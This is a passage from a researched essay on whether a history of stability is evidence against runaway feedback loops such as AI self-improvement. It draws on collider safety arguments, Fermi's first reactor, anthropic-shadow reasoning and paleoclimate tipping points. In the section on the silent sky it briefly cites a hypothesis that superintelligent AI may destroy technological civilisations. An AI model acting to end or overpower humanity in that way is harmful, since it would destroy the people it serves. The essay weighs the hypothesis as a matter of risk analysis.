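Most black holes made in particle collisions would have an electric charge, because they would form from charged quarks. Ordinary electrical forces slow any charged particle that moves through matter. Giddings and Mangano calculated that the Earth would stop singly charged black holes with masses up to about 7 TeV (a unit physicists use for both energy and mass), and the Sun would stop ones well above 100 TeV. The LHC's total collision energy is 14 TeV, so it could make nothing heavier. The survival of the Earth and Sun is therefore good evidence that charged black holes from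 the LHC would be safe.

Neutral black holes were a harder case because they interact with matter only through gravity, so neither the Earth nor the Sun could be relied on to stop them. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which a black hole loses its charge but fails to evaporate. They did not want their argument to depend on that, so they turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop neutral black holes too.

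They then made two calculations, one assuming the fastest possible growth inside the Earth and the other the slowest possible growth inside a dense star. The LHC could make black holes only if space has extra dimensions that strengthen gravity at short range, and how fast the black holes grew would depend on the distance at which gravity returns to normal. If that distance is below about 200 ångströms (20 billionths of a metre), a black hole trapped in the Earth would take longer than the natural lifetime of the solar system to do any damage. If it is above about 15 ångströms, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers know to be more than a billion years old. Because the two ranges overlap, the Earth could be in danger only at distances where those white dwarfs would already have been destroyed.

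A legal critique, *The Black Hole Case* (2009), points out that the official review was worded less carefully than the research behind it. Giddings and Mangano had conceded that the Earth might not trap such black holes in every scenario, yet the review by Ellis and colleagues cited the Earth's survival as reassurance, and a CERN committee called the result "proof". The criticism of the wording is fair, but Ellis and colleagues also discussed the difference in speed and the dense stars, so the case for safety did not depend on the weaker argument from the Earth's survival.

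The physicists closed the gap by looking at white dwarfs, where the missing condition had held. More years of survival on Earth would not have closed it. Sceptics about AI have no equivalent of the white dwarf. They would need a past case in which machines did the research that improved the machines, at least as fast and on at least as large a scale as AI companies now hope for, without runaway improvement.

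### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

Even a careful safety argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that when a report calculates the probability of a catastrophe, the figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

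Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

One in a thousand is a fair guess. Ord and colleagues cite a model of retractions in biomedical journals which implied that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal got the scrutiny of the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also give the example of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. Its designers were experts in a hard science and knew the stakes, but they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Their model of the reactions had treated as inert the lithium-7, which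 in fact supplied most of the energy.

Physicists put one of the risks from an earlier American collider, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, below two in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the whole argument had a 0.3% chance of being flawed. The collider ran for five years before anyone noticed that the argument ignored an observation selection effect. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano has spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to justify treating such a number as the actual chance of disaster.

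Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for stacking several arguments, since the later ones still apply if the earlier ones fail, but they did not consider the matter settled. They imagined a limit of 1,000 expected deaths, with 6.5 billion lives at stake. Even if the safety case had only one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, meeting that limit would require the chance of disaster given a flaw to be below 0.15%, and they saw no argument for a figure that low. This is the weakest part of their reasoning, because a flawed argument can easily have a true conclusion. Someone who believes that most flaws in the safety case would be harmless could defend a far smaller number, but they would have to justify that belief.

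They also answer the objection that this reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of a way that dropping a pencil could end the world, so holding on to it is just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. The correction matters only when someone claims that a catastrophe with a plausible mechanism is very unlikely.

Claims about AI are rarely that extreme, but the worked example shows the same effect. A 10% chance that the past didn't test the loop raises the final probability from 1% to 10%. To keep that probability near 1%, a sceptic must be about 99% sure that the past did test the loop, and a list of uneventful loops can't justify that much confidence.

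### Chicago Pile-1

The world's first nuclear reactor shows how the argument fails. In October and November 1942, Enrico Fermi's group at the University of Chicago built a pile, layer by layer, from graphite blocks containing lumps of uranium and uranium oxide. The gain of the fission loop, which physicists call k, is the number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. In a small pile, so many neutrons escape through the surface that k stays below 1. A larger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons, so k rises as the pile grows.

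Fermi later recalled, in an account on the Nuclear Museum's website, that physicists had built and tested 30 piles below the critical size before the full one. None ran away, and neither did the new pile at 20, 40 or 50 layers. After 55 quiet layers, Laplace's rule would have given a probability of 56/57, or 98%, that the next would also be quiet. But the chain reaction could sustain itself at about layer 56.

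A pile that will become critical at layer 56 and a pile that will never become critical are both stable for the first 55 layers. The likelihood ratio between these two hypotheses is therefore exactly 1, so 55 quiet layers are no evidence for one over the other. They only rule out a critical size of 55 layers or fewer. The layers also differed from one another, because each one raised k.

Fermi did not rely on the quiet. Uranium emits a few neutrons spontaneously, and these act as a steady outside push. Below the threshold, the loop multiplies them by the same sum as any other push,

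M = 1/(1 − k).

*Effect Of Reactivity Changes On Subcritical Multiplication* (1993), from a US Department of Energy training handbook, gives an example of a reactor with a source of 1,000 neutrons per second. The reactor's level is 2,500 neutrons per second at k = 0.6 and 71,400 at k = 0.986. Both levels are stable, but they are easy to distinguish with a neutron counter.

M is awkward to extrapolate because it grows without limit near the threshold, whereas its inverse, 1/M = 1 − k, falls to zero. DOE's *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* (1993), from the same handbook, explains that operators usually don't know the strength of their neutron source, but they don't need it to track 1/M. They take a count before they start, divide it by each later count, and watch the result approach zero.

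Fermi's group did much the same thing. Every night they left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, where neutrons made it radioactive, and in the morning they measured its activity, A. A bigger pile gives a higher count even if its material only just replaces the neutrons it absorbs, but then A grows with the square of the pile's effective radius, R, and R²/A stays constant. If the material more than replaces them, R²/A falls as the pile grows and reaches zero at the critical size. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) lists the results, some of which appear here.

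| Layers completed | Foil activity A (counts per minute) | R²/A |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 29 | 221 | 229 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |

A straight line through the first two rows reaches zero at about layer 49. The second and third rows give layer 52, the next pair gives 54, and the last pair gives 56. The early forecasts put the threshold several layers too early, which is the safer error, and they improved as the pile grew. By layer 29, barely halfway, the measurements showed that a threshold was coming and roughly where, which the pile's stability alone would not have shown even at layer 55.

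The physicists could therefore prepare by inserting strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, well before the critical layer. They took the strips out once a day to check how close the pile was to going critical, and they built one layer past the threshold. On 2 December 1942 they withdrew the last strip, k rose to as much as 1.0006, and the neutron count began to double about once a minute until the safety rods stopped the reaction at about half a watt. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's public account of the bomb project, also describes a graph of the raw neutron activity, which shoots upwards, and calls it "less useful but more direct and dramatic" than the graph that falls to zero.

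People can measure a feedback loop's approach to the runaway threshold even when the absence of a runaway is very weak evidence. For any loop with a roughly constant gain below 1, they can calculate the gain by comparing the total change with the outside push. If the total change rose from 2 to 5 to 10 times the push, the gain would have risen from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.9 before any runaway occurred. Climate scientists look for early-warning signals for a similar reason.

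Fermi had advantages that are hard to reproduce elsewhere. He understood how the neutron count depended on the gain, could allow for the pile's growing size, and added material in small steps. If his group had gone from 36 layers to 60 in a single night, the last reading before the threshold would have been an R²/A of 149, and the pile would have shown no sign of trouble. AI companies train new models in large steps, and the outside push keeps changing because they spend more money and hire more people every year. Taking a reading like Fermi's requires first separating that push from the gain.

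## Whether survivors can infer safety from survival

Premise 3 of the argument from past stability was that people would have seen a runaway. But a runaway that killed everyone would have left nobody to see it. Anyone who looks back therefore finds no such runaway, whether the risk was tiny or enormous. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some histories leave observers.

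### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, tried to calculate how large the bias is. Suppose that a catastrophe, such as the eruption of a supervolcano, had a probability P of happening in some past period, and that humanity had a probability Q of surviving it. There are people today if the catastrophe didn't happen, which has a probability of 1 − P, or if it happened and they survived, which has a probability of PQ. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that it happened, given that people are here, is

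PQ/(1 − P + PQ).

In their example, P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, so the result is 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. Survivors who took 9% for the true risk would be too low by a factor of 5.5. In general the factor is

η = (1 − P + PQ)/Q,

which grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history gives no basis for confidence about any event that would certainly have wiped out humanity. The "shadow" is the set of past disasters that nobody could have lived to discover.

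They expect the bias to affect estimates of hazards that could have killed our ancestors, that are poorly understood, and whose frequency scientists estimate mainly from the Earth's own record. Supervolcanoes are a good example, since the Toba eruption about 74,000 years ago may have reduced humanity to around 1,000 people. The bias should matter less for collisions with passing stars, because astronomers can count the nearby stars without relying on the Earth's record.

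### A bound from the Earth's late formation

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, looked for evidence free of this bias. For most of the disasters people feared from particle colliders, they could use objects whose destruction would not have affected life on Earth, as Giddings and Mangano later did with white dwarfs. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole, and many stars are more than 10 billion years old.

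This method does not work for vacuum decay, a hypothetical disaster in which empty space drops into a lower energy state. The change would spread at the speed of light in a bubble that destroys everything it reaches. Nobody could see other planets being destroyed, because the light from their destruction would arrive with the bubble.

Tegmark and Bostrom therefore used the Earth's formation date, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay happens at a constant rate, with an average wait of τ, the probability that a region of space lasts until time t is e^(−t/τ). If τ were 1 billion years, a region would be about 55 times less likely to last 9.1 billion years than 5.1 billion, and nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early. Observers also need time to evolve, but under a constant rate this delay reduces the survival probability of early and late planets by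 the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

They multiplied an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each date by this survival probability, then calculated how often an observer's planet would be as young as the Earth or younger. This rules out a τ below 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence and below 1.1 billion at 99.9%. Natural collisions should trigger any such disaster at least 1,000 times as often as colliders would, so they put the annual risk from colliders below one in a trillion.

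The physicist Adrian Kent objected in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that an asteroid can destroy only a planet that already exists, so frequent asteroid strikes would not make late-forming planets any rarer among the survivors. The formation date is informative only about disasters that would also have stopped the planet from forming. This is correct, but vacuum decay is such a disaster, and the extended version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper, in which they thank Kent for spotting loopholes, needs the formation date only for vacuum decay. Kent's doubts about the collider figure are harder to answer. He pointed out that, on sufficiently cautious assumptions, the physicists who supplied the factor of 1,000 could defend only a factor of 10.

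### Survival as evidence

*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) argues that none of this was necessary, because survival is evidence that the risk is low. For example, suppose that Q is still 0.1 and that survivors find one eruption in the last 11 periods. They want to compare two possible eruption rates, 1/2 and 1/11 per period.

If the eruption rate is 1/2 per period, the chance that nothing fatal happens in 11 periods is 0.14%. If it is 1/11, the chance is 39%. Survival therefore favours the lower rate by about 280 to 1. Among histories with survivors, the chance of finding exactly one eruption is 39% at the higher rate and 10% at the lower one, which favours the higher rate by about 4 to 1. Together, these results favour the lower rate by about 72 to 1. The survivors would get the same ratio if they ignored the danger and treated the eruptions like heads in a series of coin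 tosses.

The two effects always combine in this way. The probability of k eruptions in n periods, all of them survived, is proportional to

(PQ)^k (1 − P)^(n−k).

The factor Q^k doesn't depend on P, so it can't favour one rate over another. The rest is the ordinary formula for coin flips, which is largest when P equals the observed frequency, k/n. According to Thomas, the anthropic shadow comes from counting only the second effect, the 4 to 1 ratio, and leaving out the 280 to 1 ratio.

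A defender can reply that survivors cannot use the 280 to 1 ratio, since they could not have observed anything other than their own survival. Thomas answers with a Martian called Jill, who studies the Earth from a planet with no risk of extinction. She could have discovered that everyone on Earth was dead, so she can certainly treat their survival as evidence of a low eruption rate. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows everything that Jill knows about its history. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and it is hard to see how that could be evidence about volcanoes for either of them.

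Toby Crisford makes a similar case in *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022), with a game of Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. If survival were no evidence of which gun the player had picked, the player would have no reason to prefer either gun for a second round. But players who keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, while players who switch survive both about once in 1,000.

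### Where the two sides part

The disagreement is about whether our existence today counts as evidence about the risk or should be taken as given. Taking survival as given seems absurd for a single player of Russian roulette with a single gun, but less absurd in a universe with many inhabited planets, where somebody survives whatever the risk.

Suppose a million inhabited planets each face a danger. Each planet has one generation before the danger and, if it survives, another of the same size after it. If the danger is high, 1,000 planets survive, and if it is low, 990,000 do. The conclusion that someone in a later generation should draw about the danger depends on the rule they use for self-locating evidence, which is evidence about who, where or when one is.

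Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from a "reference class" of observers. Under the self-indication assumption, they should instead favour any hypothesis that makes their own existence more likely, which usually means one with more observers. The table shows how strongly survival supports the low-risk hypothesis under each assumption.

| Rule | Support for low risk over high risk |
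|---|---|
| Self-sampling, among later generations only | 1 to 1 |
| Self-sampling, among all generations | about 500 to 1 |
| Self-indication | 990 to 1 |

Only the first rule produces the shadow. Crisford concludes that the shadow requires many inhabited planets and a reference class limited to observers at the same point in history. Such a class is hard to define, because "the same point" could mean 4.5 billion years after a planet formed or 100,000 years after its inhabitants began to speak. Crisford notes that Bostrom himself had argued that anthropic conclusions are respectable only if they don't depend much on the choice of class.

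The other rules have drawbacks too. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) note that self-indication leads people to believe in heavily populated universes merely because such universes offer more chances to exist. They prefer a different method, and argue that the choice of reference class doesn't really matter as long as the class is large enough for the question. A class that leaves out everyone who lived before the danger seems too small for a question about how many planets survive it.

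Thomas starts from the principle that people in ordinary situations should match their beliefs to the known chances, and he doesn't rely on self-indication. He sees no reason to give up this principle just because a coin toss might affect how many people exist. It seems a better starting point than self-indication, though he admits it is controversial.

The choice matters a great deal for premise 3. In the earlier worked example, a past that had certainly tested the loop reduced a 50% belief in it to 1%. If the loop would have killed everyone and the shadow is real, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the belief stays at 50%. If Thomas is right, the belief still falls to 1%. He also recalculates Tegmark and Bostrom's bound using only the fact that our region of space has survived for 13.7 billion years, and gets a stronger one: τ is at least 4.5 billion years at the same 95% level. Their weaker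 bound is still useful to anyone unsure about the shadow.

### Planets that stayed habitable

The Earth's climate has allowed liquid water for 3 to 4 billion years, although the Sun has become about 30% brighter and an imbalance in the carbon cycle could freeze the oceans within a few million years. Most scientists credit feedbacks that oppose changes in temperature. But scientists could only have evolved on a planet that stayed habitable, so the Earth may have stayed habitable by luck.

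Tyrrell (2020), in *Chance played a role in determining whether Earth stayed habitable*, tested both explanations by simulating 100,000 planets. Each planet's only variable was its surface temperature. Each had a random set of feedbacks that warmed or cooled it at different temperatures, and a random long-term trend, like the brightening of a star. Each run also included thousands of small random shocks and an average of two or three large ones, representing eruptions and asteroid impacts. A run succeeded if the temperature stayed between −10 °C and 60 °C for 3 billion years. Tyrrell ran every planet 100 times, changing only the starting temperature and the shocks.

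About 1.45% of the 10 million runs succeeded. Of the 100,000 planets, each run 100 times, 8,710 succeeded at least once and only one succeeded every time. According to the University of Southampton's *Chance played a major role in keeping Earth fit for life* (2020), about 8,000 of the successful planets succeeded in fewer than 50 runs, and about 4,500 in fewer than 10.

The Earth has had only one run, so the best comparison in Tyrrell's simulations is a planet that survived its first. Such a planet had a 39% chance of surviving a second run. That chance would have been 1.45%, the same as for any other planet, if survival were pure luck, and 100% if feedbacks alone determined it. The survivors were therefore about 27 times more likely to survive again than they would have been by luck alone. This illustrates Thomas's point that survivors are more stable than average, although most of them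 still failed on the second run.

Earth's record is therefore good evidence that the planet has some stabilising feedbacks, but it doesn't prove that they were strong enough to guarantee survival. In a separate test, Tyrrell simulated a planet with no feedbacks 1,000 times, and it became uninhabitable every time. A planet with ideal feedbacks, facing the same mild shocks and no long-term trend, never did.

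The 39% is not a forecast for the Earth. Each rerun started at a new random temperature, which could put a planet straight into a zone of runaway cooling, whereas the Earth starts from a state that has already lasted. The figure also depends on the invented range of feedbacks and shocks. Tyrrell tried 37 variations of the model, and every one gave a result somewhere between pure luck and pure stability, though the success rates differed greatly. David Waltham, a geophysicist whom Eos interviewed, found this somewhat inevitable, because the model has both luck and stability built into it. His criticism of the headline result is fair, but it does less to weaken the point that we can't tell from one long success whether a planet is very stable or moderately stable and lucky.

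Turchin (2022) argues in *A Pin and a Balloon* that if the shadow is real, a sterilising climate catastrophe may be long overdue, and a surprisingly small human push could set off runaway warming. This conclusion depends on the shadow being real. In Tyrrell's simulations, survival was a sign of stability, not of impending disaster. But humans may be pushing the climate in a way that past shocks never did, in which case premise 4 fails whether or not the shadow is real.

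### Runaways that leave witnesses

If everyone survives a runaway, Q is 1, so the formula for the shadow gives back P, η is 1, and there is no bias to correct. A loop that merely made growth faster would have left plenty of people to notice it. World population grew hyperbolically for centuries, and people who lived through that growth left records that researchers later used to measure it. The deaths of witnesses therefore can't explain the absence of an explosion in science or economic output.

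Even for lethal runaways, the anthropic shadow adds little to the debate about AI. No computers existed in 1850, so we don't need a selection effect to explain why AI killed nobody then. Tegmark and Bostrom exclude dangers that arise only after a technology is developed, and Ćirković and colleagues say that we can generally learn little about man-made hazards from deep history. The usual problem with the past as evidence about AI is that the self-improvement loop was never tried, and an observer whose survival was never at risk would face the same problem.

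### The silent sky

Some sceptics look for those missing trials on other planets. If civilisations often built runaway AI, some of it should have spread through space and rebuilt whatever it reached, but astronomers see no sign of this. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* treats this lack of evidence as a reason to think progress may level off before AI can do anything visible from other stars.

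*SIA says AI is no big threat* combines the absence of visible alien civilisations with the self-indication assumption, or SIA. Some obstacle, often called the Great Filter, stops most lifeless planets from producing a civilisation that visibly spreads through space. SIA favours universes with many civilisations at our stage, so the main obstacle probably lies ahead of us. An AI explosion that transformed the visible universe would require us to get past it, and is therefore unlikely. This does not mean we are safe, because the obstacle could be extinction. Garrett (2024) suggests in *Is artificial intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* that superintelligent AI itself may end civilisations, typically within 200 years of their becoming technological and before they can settle other planets.

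The argument's main weakness is that nobody knows how many civilisations have ever built AI. If none have, the sky would be silent however explosive AI is. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* concedes that we may be unique, in which case the rest of the universe provides no evidence about whether AI is safe.

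## What past climates show about runaway and tipping

Climate sceptics ask why earlier periods of high carbon dioxide did not lead to runaway warming if warming really causes more warming. This is a fairly good argument that the gain is below 1, though not that there is no feedback. Eruptions, asteroid impacts and changes in the Earth's orbit have disturbed the climate throughout its history. If the gain had usually been above 1, one of these disturbances would have grown until something else stopped it.

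But this bound is loose. A sceptical article quoted by Skeptical Science accepts that doubling carbon dioxide would by itself warm the Earth by about 1.2 °C. The total would be 2.4 °C with a gain of 0.5, and 12 °C with a gain of 0.9. To choose between such values, scientists have to measure how much the climate changed in response to pushes of roughly known size.

### From old temperatures to a gain

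A warmer planet radiates more heat into space. When extra carbon dioxide traps heat, the planet therefore warms only until it radiates the surplus away. Climate scientists call this stabilising effect the Planck response. If it were the only feedback, each doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2 °C. Other feedbacks amplify the warming. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, and melting ice uncovers darker land and sea that absorb more sunlight.

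Climate sensitivity, S, is the final warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide once these feedbacks have acted. By the usual sum for a constant gain, S = 1.2/(1 − g), so

g = 1 − 1.2/S.

*Paleoclimate pattern effects help constrain climate sensitivity and 21st-century warming* (Cooper, Armour and colleagues, 2026) estimated climate sensitivity, S, from two past climates. One was a warm period in the Pliocene epoch, 3.3 to 3.0 million years ago, when the air held nearly as much carbon dioxide as it does today. Recent reconstructions suggest it was about 4 °C warmer than the pre-industrial climate, 1 °C more than scientists had thought. The other was the coldest part of the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago. Taken at face value, both imply a sensitivity of nearly 5 °C.

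But the Pliocene also had smaller ice sheets, more northern vegetation and different coastlines, which concentrated the warming in the Southern Ocean and the North Atlantic. Warming there thins the low clouds that reflect sunlight, so it amplifies itself more than the evenly spread warming from carbon dioxide does. Cooper and colleagues ran five atmosphere models with both patterns of sea temperature, and the Pliocene pattern produced the stronger feedback in all five. The North American ice sheets of the last ice age had a similar effect. After correcting for both, Cooper and colleagues arrived at a best estimate of 2.8 °C, with a 90% range from 2.1 to 4.0 °C.

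| Estimate | Warming per doubling | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 1.2 °C | 0 |
| Low end of the corrected range | 2.1 °C | 0.43 |
| Best corrected estimate | 2.8 °C | 0.57 |
| High end of the corrected range | 4.0 °C | 0.70 |
| Pliocene at face value | 4.8 °C | 0.75 |

A slightly different Planck response would shift these gains by a few hundredths, leaving all of them well below 1. The gap between 0.75 and 0.57 is more instructive because it shows that applying the Pliocene's gain directly to the present would overestimate today's, even though the carbon dioxide level was almost the same. Scientists could correct this error because they knew which conditions had differed and could simulate their effects.

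### Half a billion years without a hot runaway

The Earth has been much hotter than it was in the Pliocene. In *A 485-million-year history of Earth's surface temperature*, Judd, Tierney and colleagues combined chemical traces of ancient sea temperatures, mostly from fossils, with more than 850 climate simulations. For each of 85 periods, they started with a wide spread of simulated climates and shifted it towards the ones that best matched the chemical evidence. The global average temperature, now about 15 °C, ranged from 11 °C in the recent ice ages to 36 °C about 90 million years ago, and was above 25 °C for 41% of the time.

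Even in the tropics, average air temperature varied between 22 and 42 °C, which contradicts an old idea that a natural thermostat limits tropical heat. So the climate changed a lot when something pushed it, but it never reached a state like that of Venus.

Over these timescales, temperature rose by about 8 °C for each doubling of carbon dioxide, which would correspond to a gain of 0.85. This figure is higher than the one from Cooper and colleagues partly because it includes slow feedbacks, such as the growth and decay of ice sheets. It also includes the effects of anything else that changed along with carbon dioxide, so Judd and colleagues call it an "apparent" sensitivity and warn against comparing the two. They also found that temperature followed carbon dioxide as if the Sun had hardly changed, although the Sun brightened by about 4% over the period, which should have warmed the planet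 as much as two or three doublings of carbon dioxide. They couldn't fully explain this, but changes in reflectivity or in other greenhouse gases may have compensated. Without knowing what kept the balance, we can't be sure that it will hold under new conditions.

The record is also coarse. Its periods average nearly six million years, so a jump that lasted 50,000 years could disappear into an average. RealClimate (2024), a blog by climate scientists, notes that the method suits long-term change rather than short-term variability. Judd and colleagues did separate out one short event, the Palaeocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum of 56 million years ago, when a large release of carbon raised the global average to about 34 °C. Skeptical Science says tortoises and alligators lived on Ellesmere Island, in the Canadian Arctic, and calls the event probably the hottest of the past 600 million years, although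 the newer reconstruction has a hotter period in the Cretaceous.

The thermal maximum shows that a large warming can end without a runaway, but it is only partly reassuring. The climate was already warm, with little ice left to melt. Caballero and Huber (2013), in *State-dependent climate sensitivity in past warm climates*, infer that either slow feedbacks were strong or fast feedbacks had become stronger than they are today.

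### Old methane that stayed put

Some loops are easier to test one at a time. Frozen Arctic soils hold large stores of old carbon, as do methane hydrates, ice-like solids that trap methane under the seabed. Warming could release methane from these stores, which would warm the planet further and release more. If this loop were strong, the end of the last ice age should have set it off, because the world warmed by about 4 °C and the Arctic by more.

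Air bubbles in polar ice show that methane did rise at that time, sometimes abruptly. The rise alone does not identify the source, since wetlands also emit more methane when the climate becomes warmer and wetter. Radiocarbon, a radioactive form of carbon, can distinguish wetland methane from methane released by ancient stores. Living plants take in radiocarbon from the air, so wetland methane contains about as much of it as the air does. Half of any radiocarbon decays in about 5,700 years, so methane from ancient stores contains little or none.

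Petrenko, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Minimal geological methane emissions during the Younger Dryas–Preboreal abrupt warming event*, applied this test to a sudden warming about 11,600 years ago, when atmospheric methane rose by about 50%. Radiocarbon in methane is so rare that each measurement needed about a tonne of ancient ice, which the team collected at Taylor Glacier in Antarctica. Cosmic rays also make radiocarbon inside the ice, so the team corrected for this by measuring carbon monoxide, in which the effect is much larger. They found that old carbon could account for at most 19% of the methane rise, at 95% confidence. Wetlands probably supplied most of the added methane.

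That event was short, and frozen ground or seabed might respond only after a delay. *Old carbon reservoirs were not important in the deglacial methane budget* (Dyonisius, Petrenko and colleagues, 2020) therefore added 11 measurements from between 15,000 and 8,000 years ago. Emissions of methane without radiocarbon stayed below 19 million tonnes a year, out of a total of roughly 140 to 210 million, and no delayed surge followed. Other evidence shows hydrates were breaking down and permafrost was thawing at the time, so the loop was active, but little of the methane reached the air. Bacteria can consume much of the methane as it rises through seawater, and thawing soils release most of their carbon as carbon dioxide.

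The test is less decisive for permafrost, whose carbon is often only a few thousand years old and still contains some radiocarbon. Dyonisius and colleagues calculated that this carbon could have supplied as much as 27% of all methane emissions at one point, though they consider the calculation speculative. They also call the end of the ice age only a partial analogue for the present, because it began from a much colder climate, with ice sheets covering land that is now permafrost. The Arctic later became warmer than it is today, but stayed cooler than most projections for 2100. Within those limits, this is a strong negative result, because the warming could well have set off the feedback and the ice preserved a record of its effect.

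### When long stability ended

The last runaway change in climate ended 150 million years before Judd and colleagues' record begins. Between 717 and 635 million years ago, ice twice spread to the equator, in what geologists call Snowball Earth. Someone who had only the later record could easily conclude that nothing like this was possible.

A feedback loop caused the freeze. Ice reflects sunlight, which cools the planet and makes more ice. The gain is below 1 while ice stays near the poles, but it rises as ice reaches lower latitudes, where sunlight is stronger and each degree of latitude covers more area. According to *The supercontinent cycle and Earth's long-term climate*, the loop sustains itself once ice comes within about 30 degrees of the equator. Each additional degree of latitude under ice then cools the planet enough to freeze the next. The global average temperature may have fallen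 to about −50 °C.

Scientists are still uncertain what pushed the ice that far. The Sun was about 6% dimmer than it is now, but *Impact-induced initiation of Snowball Earth* points out that it had been even dimmer during the billion years before the first Snowball, when there were no glaciations. In *Emplacement of the Franklin large igneous province*, Pu, Macdonald and colleagues (2022) dated vast eruptions to around the time the ice arrived. The eruptions were in what is now Arctic Canada, which was then close to the equator. Sulphate from eruptions normally cools the climate for only a few years. *High-precision CA-ID-TIMS zircon U-Pb geochronology*, a review of the dating evidence, notes that a few years could be enough if the cooling carried the ice past its threshold.

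Ice sheets in the tropics probably reached most of their volume within 200,000 to 300,000 years, and the sea ice spread faster. The runaway ended when there was almost no open water left to freeze. Escaping the frozen state took much longer. Volcanoes kept emitting carbon dioxide, while the chemical weathering of rocks, which normally removes it from the air, had almost stopped. The gas accumulated until its warming effect was strong enough to melt the ice, even though the ice reflected much of the sunlight. This is hysteresis: reversing the original push is not enough to reverse the change.

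Tasistro-Hart, Macdonald and colleagues used volcanic ash in Namibia to date the start of the second Snowball (*Four-million-year Marinoan snowball shows multiple routes to deglaciation*, 2025). This Snowball lasted about 4 million years, compared with 56 million for the first. The sediments also suggest that the ice edge moved up and down by only about 6 metres, far less than ice sheets have moved in response to recent orbital cycles. So the frozen state was itself very stable. Tasistro-Hart and colleagues infer from the difference in duration that a Snowball can end in more than one way.

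An observer just before the first Snowball Earth glaciation could have looked back on a billion years without glaciation. If we divide that time into a thousand periods of a million years, Laplace's rule gives a 0.1% risk of glaciation in the next period. The calculation treats the periods as interchangeable, but volcanoes and drifting continents were changing the conditions.

During the last ice age, Greenland abruptly warmed by roughly 5 to 16 °C about 25 times, each time within a few decades. Climate scientists call these warmings Dansgaard–Oeschger events and usually attribute them to a feedback in Atlantic currents. The currents carry salty water north, where it cools and becomes dense enough to sink, and the sinking draws in more salty water. When this circulation strengthened, sea ice retreated and the exposed ocean released heat into the air. Researchers still disagree about the trigger.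 Meltwater or ice-sheet changes may have contributed, and some events may have begun from random variation in the weather and the sea alone.

These runaway warmings were only regional. The circulation mostly moved heat from south to north, so Antarctica tended to cool while Greenland was warm, and the global average temperature changed much less. Greenland then cooled slowly for centuries or millennia until the circulation weakened and the cold state returned. Petrenko and colleagues studied the last abrupt warming of this general kind, which brought the Northern Hemisphere out of its final cold spell.

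The Sahara is a third case, in which the push was very gradual. Until about 5,500 years ago, much of it was grassland with lakes, because the Earth's orbit gave the north stronger summer sunshine, which drew monsoon rains inland. Plants helped maintain the rain by returning moisture to the air and darkening the ground. As the summer sunshine slowly weakened, rainfall declined and plants died off, which reduced the rain further. Dust in a sediment core from the seabed off Mauritania increases sharply within a few centuries, while sediments from Lake Yoa in northern Chad show the surrounding land drying over nearly 3,000 years. The feedback between plants and rain may therefore have crossed its threshold at different times in different places. In each place, it stopped when the vegetation had gone and the rain belt had moved south.

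In all three cases the climate crossed a tipping point, a threshold past which a system's own dynamics carry it to a different state. A gain below 1 in the old state did not guarantee that the climate would stay there, because the push, or chance, could move it to where the gain was higher. None of these runaways continued without limit.

### Faster pushes and stronger feedbacks

At the end of the last ice age, carbon dioxide rose by about 75 parts per million in 7,000 years, or about 0.01 a year. It now rises by about 2.5 parts per million a year, more than 200 times as fast. Past warm periods therefore show what happened when the climate reached high temperatures slowly, and reaching them quickly may have different results.

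Some systems tip because of the speed of a change rather than its size, which researchers call rate-induced tipping. In 1997 the climate modellers Thomas Stocker and Andreas Schmittner found this behaviour in a simple model of the ocean and atmosphere. When carbon dioxide rose to 750 parts per million within a century, the Atlantic circulation shut down permanently. When it reached the same level more slowly, the circulation only weakened. A slow rise to 750 parts per million in the past would therefore not have tested whether the circulation could survive a fast one, although a simple model cannot show that the real Atlantic would behave this way.

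The gain can also rise as the planet warms. In 2015, Bloch-Johnson, Pierrehumbert and Abbot, in *Feedback temperature dependence determines the risk of high warming*, worked out how much this could matter. Let F be the extra heating from carbon dioxide, in watts per square metre, and ΔT the warming that restores the balance. The ordinary calculation assumes that each degree of warming sheds the same amount of heat. They added a term for a change in that amount:

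−F = λΔT + a(ΔT)².

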